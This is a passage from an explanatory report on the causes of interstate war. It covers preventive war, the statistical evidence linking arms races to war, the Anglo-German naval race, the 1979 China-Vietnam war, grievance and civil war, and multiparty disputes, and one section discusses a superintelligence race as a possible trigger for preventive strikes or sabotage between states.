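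If the first to strike wins 65 per cent of the time, the perceived chance of an enemy attack needed to justify striking first drops to 25 per cent. If the first to strike wins 70 per cent of the time, any fear of attack is enough. Uncertainty about the opponent can also start the process, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where leaders arm one after another. Fearon is sceptical of the simplest version, in which each side would attack only if it expected the other to, because he thinks two governments in that position would just talk to each other.

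The historical record also counts against this route to war. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three pre-emptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six Day War of 1967. Even in 1914, according to Fearon, leaders became concerned with striking first late in the crisis, and they weighed that concern against the political damage of looking like the aggressor.

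In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) reports a much higher figure for the two types together. Using databases of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, he estimates that 29 per cent, or about 23, were pre-emptive or preventive. The databases do not record how imminent each threat was, so he cannot separate the two types. But if Reiter's count is right, most of the 23 must have been preventive, which fits Fearon's view that the preventive motive matters more than the pre-emptive one.

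Lindley's figure is rough, and the share could be from 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules. He counts a war as pre-emptive or preventive if a state that was content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. This leaves out wars started by states that both wanted conquest and feared decline, as Grey thought Germany did in 1914. It may also include some wars that began for other reasons.

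Lindley found, surprisingly, that the states that started these wars had less than half the power of the states they attacked, whereas attackers that wanted to change the status quo had at least twice the power of their victims. A long time horizon can make attacking look better than waiting, even at bad odds. In the two-round example, a state with a less than even chance of winning never attacks, but over ten rounds a state with a 30 per cent chance would attack to avoid a sudden loss of 0.1.

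Pre-emptive wars are rare, but one of the three Reiter identified was the First World War, so their rarity offers only limited reassurance about the risk of catastrophic war.

### Superintelligence as a sudden shift

Some American commentators want the United States to race to build superintelligence because they expect it to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the same premise to argue against a race. It assumes the advantage is real and asks how a well-informed rival would respond.

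Katzke and Futerman argue that the advantage would probably have to come from a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere with it in time. The advantage would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. A rival that saw such a jump coming would have a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished. They call this a pre-emptive attack, but the usual term is preventive, because the attack would aim to stop a future shift in power. They suggest that the attacker might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited.

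They consider three ways in which the United States might race without provoking an attack:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- It might hide the project, though its energy use, supply chains and researchers would be hard to conceal.
- China might think it could win the race itself. That would take a very close race, with no spare time for safety.

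If China could steal American models, it would fall less far behind and have less reason to attack, but the United States would lose the lead it was racing for. Tighter security would protect that lead but restore China's motive to attack. It would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, which would be easier to destroy.

Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race, in which players who were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, because anyone playing such a game has already accepted that the race matters.

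Cotton-Barratt separates two dangers that can also be distinguished in the model. In fundamental instability, no peaceful arrangement exists that everyone has an interest in keeping, as with the shift of 0.5 in the two-round example. In failure to navigate, such an arrangement exists but leaders do not find it in time, perhaps because they misread the situation or hold out for terms they wrongly think are fair. An example is a state that attacks over a shift of 0.3 that it mistook for 0.5.

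Cotton-Barratt thinks failure to navigate is probably the easier danger to reduce. States could agree early on how to share both the power and the material benefits that AI brings, since many people and institutions want power for its own sake. This would also help with instability, because a declining state that could count on a share of the future would have less reason to attack. AI systems might eventually inspect weapons programmes or enforce treaties, but he says nobody could yet trust them with this. He thinks a lasting slowdown in AI would probably help, while a temporary pause could make the period after it more explosive.

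He is not confident about the size of the risk. He suggests that, from the outside, we might think AI is as likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. Even then, the expected risk would be about five times today's, which is the average of a tenth of today's risk and ten times it.

Other writers also treat the commitment problem as central. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that preventive war is especially plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate the others. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, ranks commitment problems above private information as a cause of war before superintelligence arrives. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might solve the problem by helping states make binding commitments. Under the model, though, that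 help would have to arrive before the shift in power it was meant to make safe.

### Threatening sabotage

A state that is falling behind has options short of war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states could deter each other's bids for dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could escalate from covert interference and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.

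In the two-round example, sabotage could remove the motive for war without being very reliable. Suppose that the declining state faces a shift of 0.5 and loses nothing by trying to stop it. If the attempt works, the state keeps its 0.6 chance of winning, and the next round is worth 0.5 to it instead of nothing. Waiting is as good as attacking if the sabotage has a one-in-five chance of success, and better if the chance is higher, provided that the sabotage does not itself start a war.

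That condition is difficult to meet. The rising state would have to treat the destruction of its most valuable project as less than an act of war, without being sure where the sabotage would stop. The threat also works only while the project remains vulnerable. If the rising state began moving its computers underground, its rival would have a reason to strike before the work was complete, and the threat would have created the kind of closing window it was meant to remove.

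Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their 2025 essay on the proposal *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. A state also cannot deter a project it does not know about, so the scheme requires good intelligence on each rival's progress. Openness about that progress would also reduce the danger of a preventive attack based on a false estimate, whether or not anyone threatened sabotage.

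### Whether leaders would attack

Rendall and colleagues' doubt about attacks on a nuclear-armed rival's data centres draws on a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. One reason for the doubt is that building a data centre does not look like preparing an invasion. Another is the threat of nuclear retaliation, which would do far more harm than the loss of 0.2 that was enough to prevent war in the two-round example. Fearon argues that AI will not remove this deterrent.

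The model also overestimates what an attack would achieve, because it assumes that a war settles the dispute and the winner keeps everything. A strike on data centres would leave the rival's government, scientists and nuclear weapons in place, and the rival could rebuild. The attacker would have risked nuclear war for a delay of uncertain length.

A preventive attack also requires leaders to believe that a decisive shift in power is coming, and those who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will not expect it to cause one. Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but that slogan is compatible with many views of what the winner would gain. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, its leaders probably do not expect the first country to build it to gain a decisive lead, or do not expect this to happen soon.

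Disbelief is unreliable protection because it could end quickly. Leaders who had ignored the subject for years would then have to estimate the shift in power, decide whether a limited strike could stay limited, and negotiate with a rival that might overtake them within months. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would be most likely if one side could see the other's AI systems rapidly improving themselves. They compare this with the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

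## What past arms races show about the risk of war

If arms races help cause wars, disputes between states that have been racing should turn into wars more often than other disputes. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace 1979) tested this on 99 serious disputes between major powers, and much of the later research responds to its result.

Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each power's arms spending to find how fast it was growing before a dispute. He then multiplied the two powers' growth rates and treated a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. He concluded that arms races were at least an early warning of war, and might well play a central part in turning disputes into wars.

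Other researchers soon objected. Wallace had not published his index, so nobody could check it. Multiplying growth rates can also make a one-sided build-up look like a race. If one state's spending grows by 30 per cent a year and its rival's by 2 per cent, the product is 60, almost the same as the 64 for two states whose spending grows by 8 per cent each.

The most serious objection concerned how Wallace counted the world wars. He entered each pair of opponents as a separate case, so a war between three allies and two enemies would count as six. One of his cases was the Soviet Union against Japan in 1945, years into the Second World War. Such cases are not independent, because a state that joins a war in progress is reacting to that war as well as to other states' arms.

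Diehl's reply, also titled *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983), examined major powers from 1816 to 1970 using a different coding of disputes and a different arms race index. A quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, but almost 77 per cent of the wars had no such build-up before them. In a sample of 86 disputes, that means 3 wars from 12 disputes with a build-up and 10 from 74 without one. Diehl found no real relationship between build-ups and war, even after allowing for one-sided build-ups or for differences between the two centuries.

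But 12 disputes are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If build-ups made no difference, we would expect about two wars among them, and Diehl's count differs from that by only one.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by combining the critics' measures of arms races with different sets of disputes. Every combination linked build-ups to war. With Diehl's measure and a larger set of 257 disputes, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed a build-up became wars. If there were no link, we would expect about six. The rate after a build-up is almost the same as the one Diehl found, but the larger set makes it much easier to distinguish from chance.

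Removing the disputed world-war pairs barely changed Sample's result. Splitting the world wars into pairs of countries may help explain why Wallace's figures were so extreme, but it does not fully explain the link between arms races and war. Sample also found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had listed as peaceful were between countries that fought each other within five years. This strengthens the evidence for the link only if counting wars within the same five years adds fewer wars among countries that were not in arms races.

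Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between rival states show a similar pattern, though the measure of build-ups is still provisional. A confrontation counts as a war in these data if at least 1,000 people died in fighting between the two states.

| | Became wars after a mutual build-up | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
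| Sample, using Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data on rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Excluding Wallace's findings, a dispute that follows a build-up is about two to three times as likely to become a war as one that does not. Even so, about three-quarters of the disputes that followed a build-up did not become wars.

### Arms races that never produce a dispute

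These comparisons cannot be used to estimate how often arms races end in war, because they include only states that had a dispute. If two states arm against each other for twenty years and both are too frightened to start a dispute, their arms race is left out. The data therefore cover only cases in which deterrence had already partly failed.

The bias could be large enough to reverse the result. In a hypothetical sample of 100 pairs of states that are in arms races and 100 that are not, the racing pairs are cautious and have only 10 disputes, 3 of which become wars. The other pairs have 50 disputes, 5 of which become wars. A researcher who looked only at disputes would conclude that arms races triple the risk of war, from 10 to 30 per cent, even though the racing pairs fought fewer wars.

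Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this by identifying arms races without reference to disputes. Among pairs of states that regarded each other as threatening competitors between 1816 and 1993, those that began to race went on to have more disputes and more wars, the opposite of what deterrence theory predicts. The result held when the researchers modelled disputes and wars as separate steps to allow for the possibility that hostility caused both the arming and the fighting.

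This is the best statistical evidence that arms races are dangerous. But Gibler and colleagues also found that arms races came before only 13 of the 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1992. If arms races really do triple the risk of war, preventing all of them would have prevented about nine of those wars. The proportion could be much higher for catastrophic wars, since rapid build-ups came before both world wars, but two cases are too few for a useful estimate.

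### Whether rivalry causes both

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that even a solid correlation between arms races and war doesn't show how the two are linked. Arming might lead to war directly, for example by making leaders more confident, or indirectly, by souring relations until a dispute breaks out. The link might also be spurious, because a bitter quarrel over territory leads two states both to arm and to fight. In that case, an arms treaty that left the quarrel unresolved would do little to prevent war.

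Rivalry, a lasting relation in which two states treat each other as enemies and have repeated disputes, is the obvious candidate for a common cause of arms races and war. Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011) applied Diehl's measure of arms races to the years 1816 to 2000 and found that a race made war more likely in "locked-in" rivalries, those with many past disputes. Sample (2012) disagreed, finding with three measures of rivalry that build-ups made escalation more likely between rivals and non-rivals alike.

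The newer data in the table cover only rivals, so the mere existence of a rivalry cannot explain the gap between 21 and 8 per cent. But some rivalries are far more hostile than others, and the most hostile rivals have the strongest reasons both to arm and to fight.

*The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) extended the research from major powers to all states and found that disputes over territory were much more likely to escalate than others in almost all circumstances. Mutual build-ups raised the chance of war in disputes between two major powers or two minor powers, but not in those between a major power and a minor one, perhaps because the weaker state cannot arm fast enough to affect the outcome.

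Sample found no pattern of escalation among major powers after the Second World War. Supporters of nuclear deterrence can reasonably cite this as evidence, since it is what we would expect from Intriligator and Brito's model of large arsenals. But major powers have fought each other on a large scale only once since 1945, in Korea. With so few wars to study, the data would look much the same whether arms races had a strong effect or none. The statistics are therefore weakest for wars between major powers, which matter most here.

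### What happens after a country raises its military budget

In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) asked more broadly how a country's risk of conflict changes after it spends more on its forces, whether or not a rival does the same. They combined SIPRI's spending figures with Uppsala University's record of conflicts, for 161 countries over 75 years. A conflict in these data involves at least one state and kills at least 25 people in battle in a year. In an average year, 26 per cent of countries were in one.

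Their main equation is:

Conflict<sub>t+h</sub> = country effect + year effect + γ<sub>h</sub> log(spending<sub>t</sub>) + β Conflict<sub>t−1</sub>

Conflict is 1 if the country is fighting in that year and 0 otherwise, and h runs from 0 to 20 years ahead. The country effect removes the influence of anything permanent about a country, such as a hostile neighbour, and the year effect removes that of changes affecting the whole world. The last term allows for the tendency of wars to continue from one year to the next, which is by far the best predictor of conflict.

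Without these controls, a 12 per cent rise in spending, about the average yearly change, goes with a 0.5 percentage point rise in the chance of conflict. With the controls, the rise shrinks to about 0.05 points in the same year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error allows for a rise of about 0.2 points. Benmelech and Monteiro regard their estimate as an upper limit because governments often raise spending when they see a war coming, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is.

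The reassuring average depends partly on recent decades, when most conflicts were civil wars. When the short-run test used only data up to a given year, the estimated effect of spending on conflict was positive for every end year until 1997, though it had been shrinking since the 1970s. For much of the Cold War, which is a closer match for a contest between great powers, higher spending may have made conflict more likely.

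Over longer periods the effect turns slightly negative. A 12 per cent rise in spending goes with a fall of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of conflict, which is still present 20 years later. If a country raised its budget by 12 per cent every year for ten years, spending would roughly triple, but its chance of being in a conflict would fall only from about 26 per cent to 24 per cent.

Deterrence may not be the only reason for the fall. Countries often spend more when a war begins, and most wars are over ten or fifteen years later regardless of spending. Controlling for conflict in the previous year partly addresses this, but would not account for a war that has just begun.

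In this analysis, Benmelech and Monteiro found no discernible effect on war between states. The whole long-run fall was in conflicts between governments and armed groups such as rebels, mostly in countries divided between large ethnic groups. A bigger army may well discourage a rebellion, but these results are weak evidence about whether it would discourage a nuclear power.

The results also differed by type of government. A 12 per cent rise in spending reduced the long-run chance of conflict by 3.6 per cent of its average level among the more democratic half of countries, but went with an increase of 0.84 per cent, close to no effect, among the more autocratic half. Benmelech and Monteiro suggest that democracies arm mainly to deter while some autocracies arm to attack, but their data don't include motives, and they found a similar divide when they sorted countries by corruption instead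 of democracy.

Wars were also deadlier when military spending was higher. When the combined spending of all participants in a conflict was 12 per cent higher, yearly battle deaths were about 1.8 per cent higher. A country that spent 12 per cent more than before lost 3.4 per cent fewer of its own people but improved its chance of winning by only about half a per cent. The 1.8 per cent rise in deaths nearly offsets the long-run fall of 2.4 per cent in the chance of conflict. On these figures, military spending has little effect on the expected number of battle deaths.

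Benmelech and Monteiro also studied pairs of countries, which is closer to the situation in an arms race. They found that the two countries' combined military spending had no significant effect on direct conflict between them. When they also counted indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies, an 11 per cent rise in combined spending cut the chance of conflict ten years later by about 5 per cent. They conclude that military spending may deter conflict between states more effectively than it deters civil war.

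That conclusion is shaky. The chance of conflict for these pairs was only about 2 per cent a year, so a 5 per cent cut amounts to a tenth of a percentage point. The sample contained at most 61 conflicts. Benmelech and Monteiro left out every pair that had never fought, directly or indirectly, because spending could hardly affect the risk of war between, say, Nigeria and Chile. When they included those pairs, the effect disappeared.

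Adding two budgets also hides whether there was a race. If the United States raises its spending and a small opponent does nothing, joint spending goes up just as it would if both had armed. This may be why Benmelech and Monteiro's results look much milder than those of Gibler and colleagues. Only 95 of the 2,324 confrontations in the newer data on rivals came after a mutual build-up, so races could be dangerous without having much effect on an average over all military spending.

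### The Anglo-German naval race

Historians can examine whether the people who chose war did so because of an arms race, which statistics cannot show. The best-known case is the competition in battleships between Britain and Germany. By Wallace's method, it would probably count as a race that ended in war, but it is not obvious that the race caused the war.

*Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), an article in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, describes how Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build two large warships for every three British ones. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the plan's designer, thought a fleet of this size would deter Britain from attacking and force it to accept Germany as an equal world power. The British were at first more worried about France and Russia. They began to build mainly against Germany only after it passed further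 laws in 1906 and 1908, the second of which raised its pace to four large ships a year.

Germans came to fear a sudden British attack, and in 1909 the British public grew alarmed at reports that Germany was building ships faster than it admitted. Britain raised taxes to pay for more ships, while Germany struggled to find the money. By the start of the war, Britain had 45 modern battleships and battle cruisers built or under construction. Germany had 26, four short of the 30 that Tirpitz's ratio required.

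Well-informed people in both countries could see early on that Britain had won. The race still took time to die away because shipbuilders wanted orders, newspapers and navy leagues had made the fleet a matter of national pride, and Tirpitz could block any compromise. Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin in February 1912 to seek an agreement but failed to get one. The encyclopedia describes the later talk of a "naval holiday" as purely propaganda.

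By July 1914 diplomats had learned to work around the naval question, and it did not cause the decision for war. But years of competition had left the British and German publics hostile to each other. Losing the race had also added to German leaders' panic that their country was losing its place as a world power, and without that panic they might not have taken such risks in the July crisis. If this is right, the danger came partly from Germany losing the race, which fits the preventive motive better than a spiral of fear between equals.

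Historians disagree about how much the naval race contributed to the war. Another article in 1914-1918-online argues that it contributed directly, while David Stevenson and others put more emphasis on the competition between armies. One view is that Germany backed Austria-Hungary and then attacked France because it feared falling behind in that competition. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues, however, that the powers' habit of threatening one another drove the arms race. If so, the arms race and the war had a common cause, as Crescenzi and Diehl suspected might be true in general.

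### Races that ended without war

In *Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016), historians compare arms races on land, at sea and in the air since the nineteenth century. Joseph Maiolo notes in the introduction that some ended in war, while others lost momentum and ended in treaties or unspoken deals. Theoretical models have not been able to predict which races would end in war.

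The Cold War nuclear race is the most important arms race that ended peacefully. Recent histories suggest that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev decided to stop it partly because of its cost and partly because it frightened them. Reagan told an adviser in 1982 that both sides' build-up could only lead to Armageddon, and Gorbachev said something similar to his party's Central Committee in 1985. Fear can therefore lead leaders to end an arms race as well as to enter one, at least when both sides believe that neither can win.

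The superpowers' arms race lasted about four decades and ended peacefully, but that does not mean the risk of war was low along the way. The race is also only one observation, however long it lasted, so we should be careful about how much reassurance we take from it.

The lessons leaders drew from earlier arms races changed what they did in later ones. After 1918, many people in Britain and the United States blamed the war on armaments and hoped that disarmament would prevent another. After 1945, both superpowers concluded from the 1930s that arming too little was the greater danger. So a pattern found among the powers of 1910 may not apply to governments that have studied what happened to those powers.

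### What military budgets leave out

Nearly all of this statistical work measures arming by spending, because governments have long published budgets that researchers can compare. Crescenzi and Diehl urged the field to rely less on spending data. It is hard even to decide when routine modernisation becomes a race, since every armed force replaces its equipment. Nioutsikos and co-authors, writing about Greece and Turkey, add that two build-ups become an arms race because of the motive behind them, which is hard to capture in data.

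Military spending also follows the size of the economy. Benmelech and Monteiro found that national output and output per person account for 81 per cent of its variation. They see this as a strength because it suggests that spending is not simply a reaction to approaching war. But it also makes spending figures less useful for detecting an arms race, since they mostly reflect economic size.

The pace of technology is even harder to see in a budget, which records what ships cost but not how quickly each new design reduces the value of existing fleets. Britain's HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in 1906, changed battleship design so much that navies began to measure their strength by counting ships of its type, but it was itself out of date by 1914.

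Budget data can show that two states are increasing military spending at the same time, but not whether either is about to make the other's weapons useless, the kind of sudden shift that makes preventive war attractive. Maiolo warned in 2016 that competition in military robots might lead to a race in autonomous fighting machines. If the decisive advances came from software or from civilian companies, such a race could be well under way before it had much effect on defence budgets.

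## How grievances accumulate and draw in other states

States may claim the same territory or the oil beneath it, compete for status in a region, or object to each other's alliances and ideology. These grievances are between governments from the start, so they can lead directly to a dispute.

Grievances inside a state usually set a government against a group it rules, such as an ethnic minority shut out of power. They become international when another government takes up the group's cause or arms its rebels. During apartheid, for example, Zambia housed the headquarters of the African National Congress, which opposed white rule in South Africa, while South Africa backed rebels in Angola and Mozambique.

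Dreyer (2008), in *The Dynamics of International Rivalry*, estimates that the chance of rivals supporting each other's domestic opponents in a given year is about 2 per cent if they have no ideological quarrel and 35 per cent if they do. Quarrels over ethnic, racial or religious identity have a similar effect, but disputes over territory or status do not.

### One dispute leads to another

In *One Issue Leads to Another* (2010), Dreyer describes an "issue spiral". An initial dispute leads each government to see the other as an enemy and to give more weight to evidence that fits this image. A vague border or a minority with ties to the rival begins to look dangerous, though nobody had worried about it before. A government may then act on the new issue, either to preempt its rival or to gain leverage in the old dispute. The rival sees this as aggression and becomes more suspicious about the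 original dispute too.

As issues accumulate, a war would settle more of them at once, so each side has more to gain from winning. Giving way on one issue also seems riskier, because the rival might press its demands on all the others.

Higher stakes make the bargaining range in Fearon's model more fragile, though they do not remove it. The range in the $100 game ran from $30 to $70. If the prize grows to $300 and war still costs each player $20, it runs from $130 to $170. The range is still $40 wide, but that is now only 13 per cent of the prize, so a smaller misjudgement of the odds can close it. Two equally confident players will fight over $100 only if each puts its own chance of winning above 70 per cent, but over $300 anything above 57 per cent is enough. The first-strike advantage needed to rule out a deal also falls.

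### The war between China and Vietnam

China supported communist North Vietnam throughout its war with the United States, but four years after that war ended, China attacked. About 80,000 Chinese troops took part in the fighting, which lasted from February to March 1979. Estimates put the casualties at 25,000 Chinese and 20,000 Vietnamese. Dreyer traces the war to seven disputes:

| Began | Dispute | How it arose |
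|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Vietnam's ties with the Soviet Union, China's rival | President Nixon's visit to China looked like a betrayal to Vietnam, which moved closer to Moscow |
| 1973 | Land border | Both sides began to see a vague border as a threat |
| 1973 | Gulf of Tonkin | Vietnam announced plans to explore for oil |
| 1975 | Paracel Islands | China had seized them from South Vietnam in 1974, partly to keep out Hanoi and the Soviet navy |
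| 1975 | Spratly Islands | Vietnam occupied them, partly in response to China's move on the Paracels |
| 1975 | Influence over Cambodia | China backed the Khmer Rouge government to avoid encirclement |
| 1978 | Vietnam's ethnic Chinese | Vietnam feared they would help China in a war, and expelled them from disputed border areas |

Vietnam signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in November 1978 and invaded Cambodia on Christmas Day. Chinese leaders said they wanted to "teach Vietnam a lesson". Dreyer thinks they feared that if they did not punish the invasion, Vietnam would challenge them on other issues.

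James Mulvenon treats the invasion of Cambodia as the war's main cause. Ramses Amer replies that China and Vietnam would probably have minded each other's influence there much less if they had not already been quarrelling over other things.

In a spiral, earlier disputes cause later ones, but the order of the disputes between China and Vietnam is uncertain. In 2008 Dreyer wrote that their rivalry began with territorial claims and that regional influence became an issue only in 1977. In 2010 he wrote that the contest for influence came first, in 1972. Both countries also hoped to find oil in the Gulf of Tonkin, which is enough to explain their dispute there without assuming that they saw each other as enemies.

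Dreyer's other case is Thailand, which sent more than 11,000 troops to fight North Vietnam although the two had no territorial dispute. But Thailand was joining a war that the United States was already fighting, so we can learn little from the case about how wars start. Because both cases ended in war, we would also need to compare them with rivals that had just as many disputes and stayed at peace.

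### Counting the issues

Dreyer's 2008 study makes that comparison across 173 rivalries between 1816 and 2000. For each year, he recorded whether the two states were contending over territory, regional status, ideology or identity. He then looked at whether they had a year of militarised conflict, meaning one in which both sides at least made a show of force.

The chance of such a conflict was about 12 per cent a year for rivals with one type of issue, 23 per cent with two and 41 per cent with three. Dreyer describes the last two figures as increases, but his coefficients imply that they are total yearly chances. His estimates for particular combinations are much higher, reaching 88 per cent for rivals that contend over territory, status and identity at once. The 88 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with 41 per cent for three types in general, and the rivals in that group include some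 unusually hostile pairs, such as India and Pakistan.

In these data, ideological disputes were associated with a larger rise in the yearly chance of militarised conflict (from 14 to 43 per cent) than territorial disputes were (from 10 to 20 per cent). Sample found that territorial disputes were the most likely to escalate, but she studied disputes that had already begun. Rivals may therefore clash more often over ideology but still be more likely to go to war over territory.

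Dreyer's figures do not show that more issues lead to more wars, because they count a show of force the same as an invasion. They also do not establish the direction of cause. If hostile governments find more things to quarrel about, as they do in the spiral theory, the number of issues would rise with hostility even if the issues had no effect of their own.

Mitchell and Thies (2011), in *Issue Rivalries*, studied disputes over borders, maritime zones and rivers in the Western Hemisphere and Western Europe. States with two or more such disputes at once used force more often than other states, but they also negotiated more often, and their disputes did not escalate to deaths or war. Only disputes in which the two sides had already used or threatened force over the same issue led towards war.

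These findings are compatible with Dreyer's, because both studies link more disputed issues to more use of force. The 1979 war between China and Vietnam is also compatible with both, as the two countries had been clashing along their border since 1973. But Mitchell and Thies did not count disputes over ideology or identity, and they left out Asia and the Middle East, where many of the most violent rivalries are.

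Disputes over more issues may lead to more negotiation because states can trade one issue for another. Suppose two states dispute a province and a fishing ground. One values the province at 80 and the fishing ground at 20, and the other has the opposite priorities. If they split both equally, each gets 50. If each takes what it values more, each gets 80. An even-odds war that did 20 worth of damage to each side would be worth 30 to each, so the trade raises each state's gain from avoiding war from 20 to 50.

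To make such a trade, each side has to find out what the other cares about most. According to *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024), states negotiating over several issues can sometimes communicate this through talk alone. Enemy images make this harder, because each side may see the other's offer as a trick.

### Whether one crisis leads to the next

A small number of rivals account for a large share of the world's crises and wars. *Strategic Rivalries, Protracted Conflict, and Crisis Escalation* (Colaresi and Thompson, 2002) found that crises between rivals were more likely to escalate than crises between other states. One possible reason is that governments learn from each crisis that coercion works, and push harder in the next.

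Crises would cluster in certain pairs of states even if one crisis did not make another more likely. Suppose that half of all pairs have a 10 per cent chance of a crisis each year and the other half have a 40 per cent chance, regardless of what happened in earlier years. A pair that has just had a crisis probably belongs to the second group, so its chance of another the next year is 34 per cent on average, compared with 22 per cent for a pair that has just had a quiet year.

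Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz similarly propose that hostility between two rivals stays around the same level for years until an outside shock changes it, and they found some evidence for this. If they are right, a long series of crises is a sign of a dangerous relationship but does not make it more dangerous.

### Whether grievance predicts civil war

Scholars of civil war disagree about whether grievance predicts violence. Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, found that it does not. They compared 161 countries between 1945 and 1999, a period in which civil wars killed at least 16 million people. At a given level of income, countries were no more likely to have a civil war if they were ethnically diverse, were dictatorships, or discriminated against minority languages or religions. Civil wars were more likely in countries with poverty, political instability,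 rough terrain or a large population. Fearon and Laitin think poverty matters mainly because poor states have weak police and armies.

Fearon and Laitin accept that rebels often have real grievances. But they argue that such grievances are too common to explain why war breaks out in one country and not in another, and that a few hundred angry people may be enough to start a war. Laitin told Stanford University's news service that meeting a rebellion's stated demands might not end it.

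In *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (2014), Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch reply that such studies measured the wrong thing. A country with many ethnic groups may share power among them, so diversity is a poor measure of grievance. So is income inequality between individuals, because rebels mostly fight as groups. Their own study measured the size of the largest ethnic group that the state discriminated against politically, and how far the poorest group's average income fell below the national average. Both predicted civil war. Discrimination was associated with wars over control of the government, and group poverty with attempts to break away.

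The results held when Buhaug and colleagues used Fearon and Laitin's own list of wars. Countries with severe discrimination were about twice as likely to have a civil war as inclusive ones. They also used data up to 1999 to forecast which of 130 countries would have a new civil war in the following decade. Of the 26 that did, they identified eight using the group measures, with nine false alarms, and four using the older measures, with ten false alarms.

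This is a real improvement, but the better model still missed 18 of the 26 wars. Even where discrimination was severe, an ethnic war over control of the government had an estimated chance of starting of about 1.3 per cent a year, or 12 per cent over ten years. Fearon and Laitin are right that most aggrieved countries stay at peace, but wrong to conclude that grievance does not help predict which of them will go to war.

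Cederman, Gleditsch and Buhaug (2013) make the same case at greater length in *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War*. The Asia Foundation's *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict* (2020), a review of the research, concludes that the link between inequality and conflict is certain only for civil war and for inequality between ethnic groups at the national level. We should be more careful about applying it to other kinds of conflict.

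### Disputes with more than two sides

A local war becomes far more dangerous if great powers join it. In *More dangerous than dyads*, Gallop (2016) reports that about 15 per cent of military disputes with more than two parties became wars, compared with 2 per cent of those with two. With exactly three parties, the figure was about 10 per cent. Some of this gap probably arises because serious disputes attract more participants.

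Gallop also shows that the presence of a third party can be enough to make bargaining fail. Suppose three equally strong states disagree about a policy that can be set anywhere from 0 to 100. State A wants 0, B wants 50 and C wants 100. Each state loses one point for every unit between the policy and its ideal, and each state that fights in a war loses another 10 points. The winner of a war sets the policy.

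If only A and C were involved, both would accept any policy from 40 to 60. But B gives A an easier target. If A fights B alone, the policy ends up at 0 half the time and 50 the other half, so A expects to lose 25 plus the 10 for the war. It will therefore reject any policy above 35. By the same reasoning, C will reject any policy below 65, so no compromise can satisfy both.

This changes if A expects C to join the war. In a three-way fight, A would lose 60 on average, so it would rather accept a policy of 50, as would B and C. C has a reason to join, because it would lose 75 on average by staying out but only 60 by fighting. Peace in this example depends on each state correctly predicting what the others would do. Gallop finds that with other strengths and preferences, war can break out even when every state is fully informed.

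His result applies to disputes over a policy that all three states have to live with, such as the future of Iran's nuclear programme. If three states are only dividing something that each wants more of, a peaceful division always exists.

### How local wars pull in great powers

Kempkey and colleagues trace three pathways from local wars to great-power war. The most direct is for great powers to back opposite sides. The chances of each step multiply, so a small change in how often leaders fail at the last step, defusing the situation, can greatly change the risk. If leaders defuse 90 per cent of dangerous cases instead of 95 per cent, the risk doubles, as it would if there were twice as many local wars.

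Kempkey and colleagues consider the South China Sea the most acute current case. Chinese ships confront Philippine ones near Second Thomas Shoal, and the United States is bound by treaty to defend the Philippines. In Sudan's civil war, at least six outside states support one side or the other.

The Cold War provides the main evidence against this pathway. The superpowers supported opposing sides in dozens of proxy wars, and none led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet army stayed out even when China attacked Vietnam, a Soviet ally. But even 40 such wars without escalation would be compatible with an escalation risk of up to about 7 per cent in each. Counting only wars between the United States and the Soviet Union also leaves out Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought each other for more than two years.

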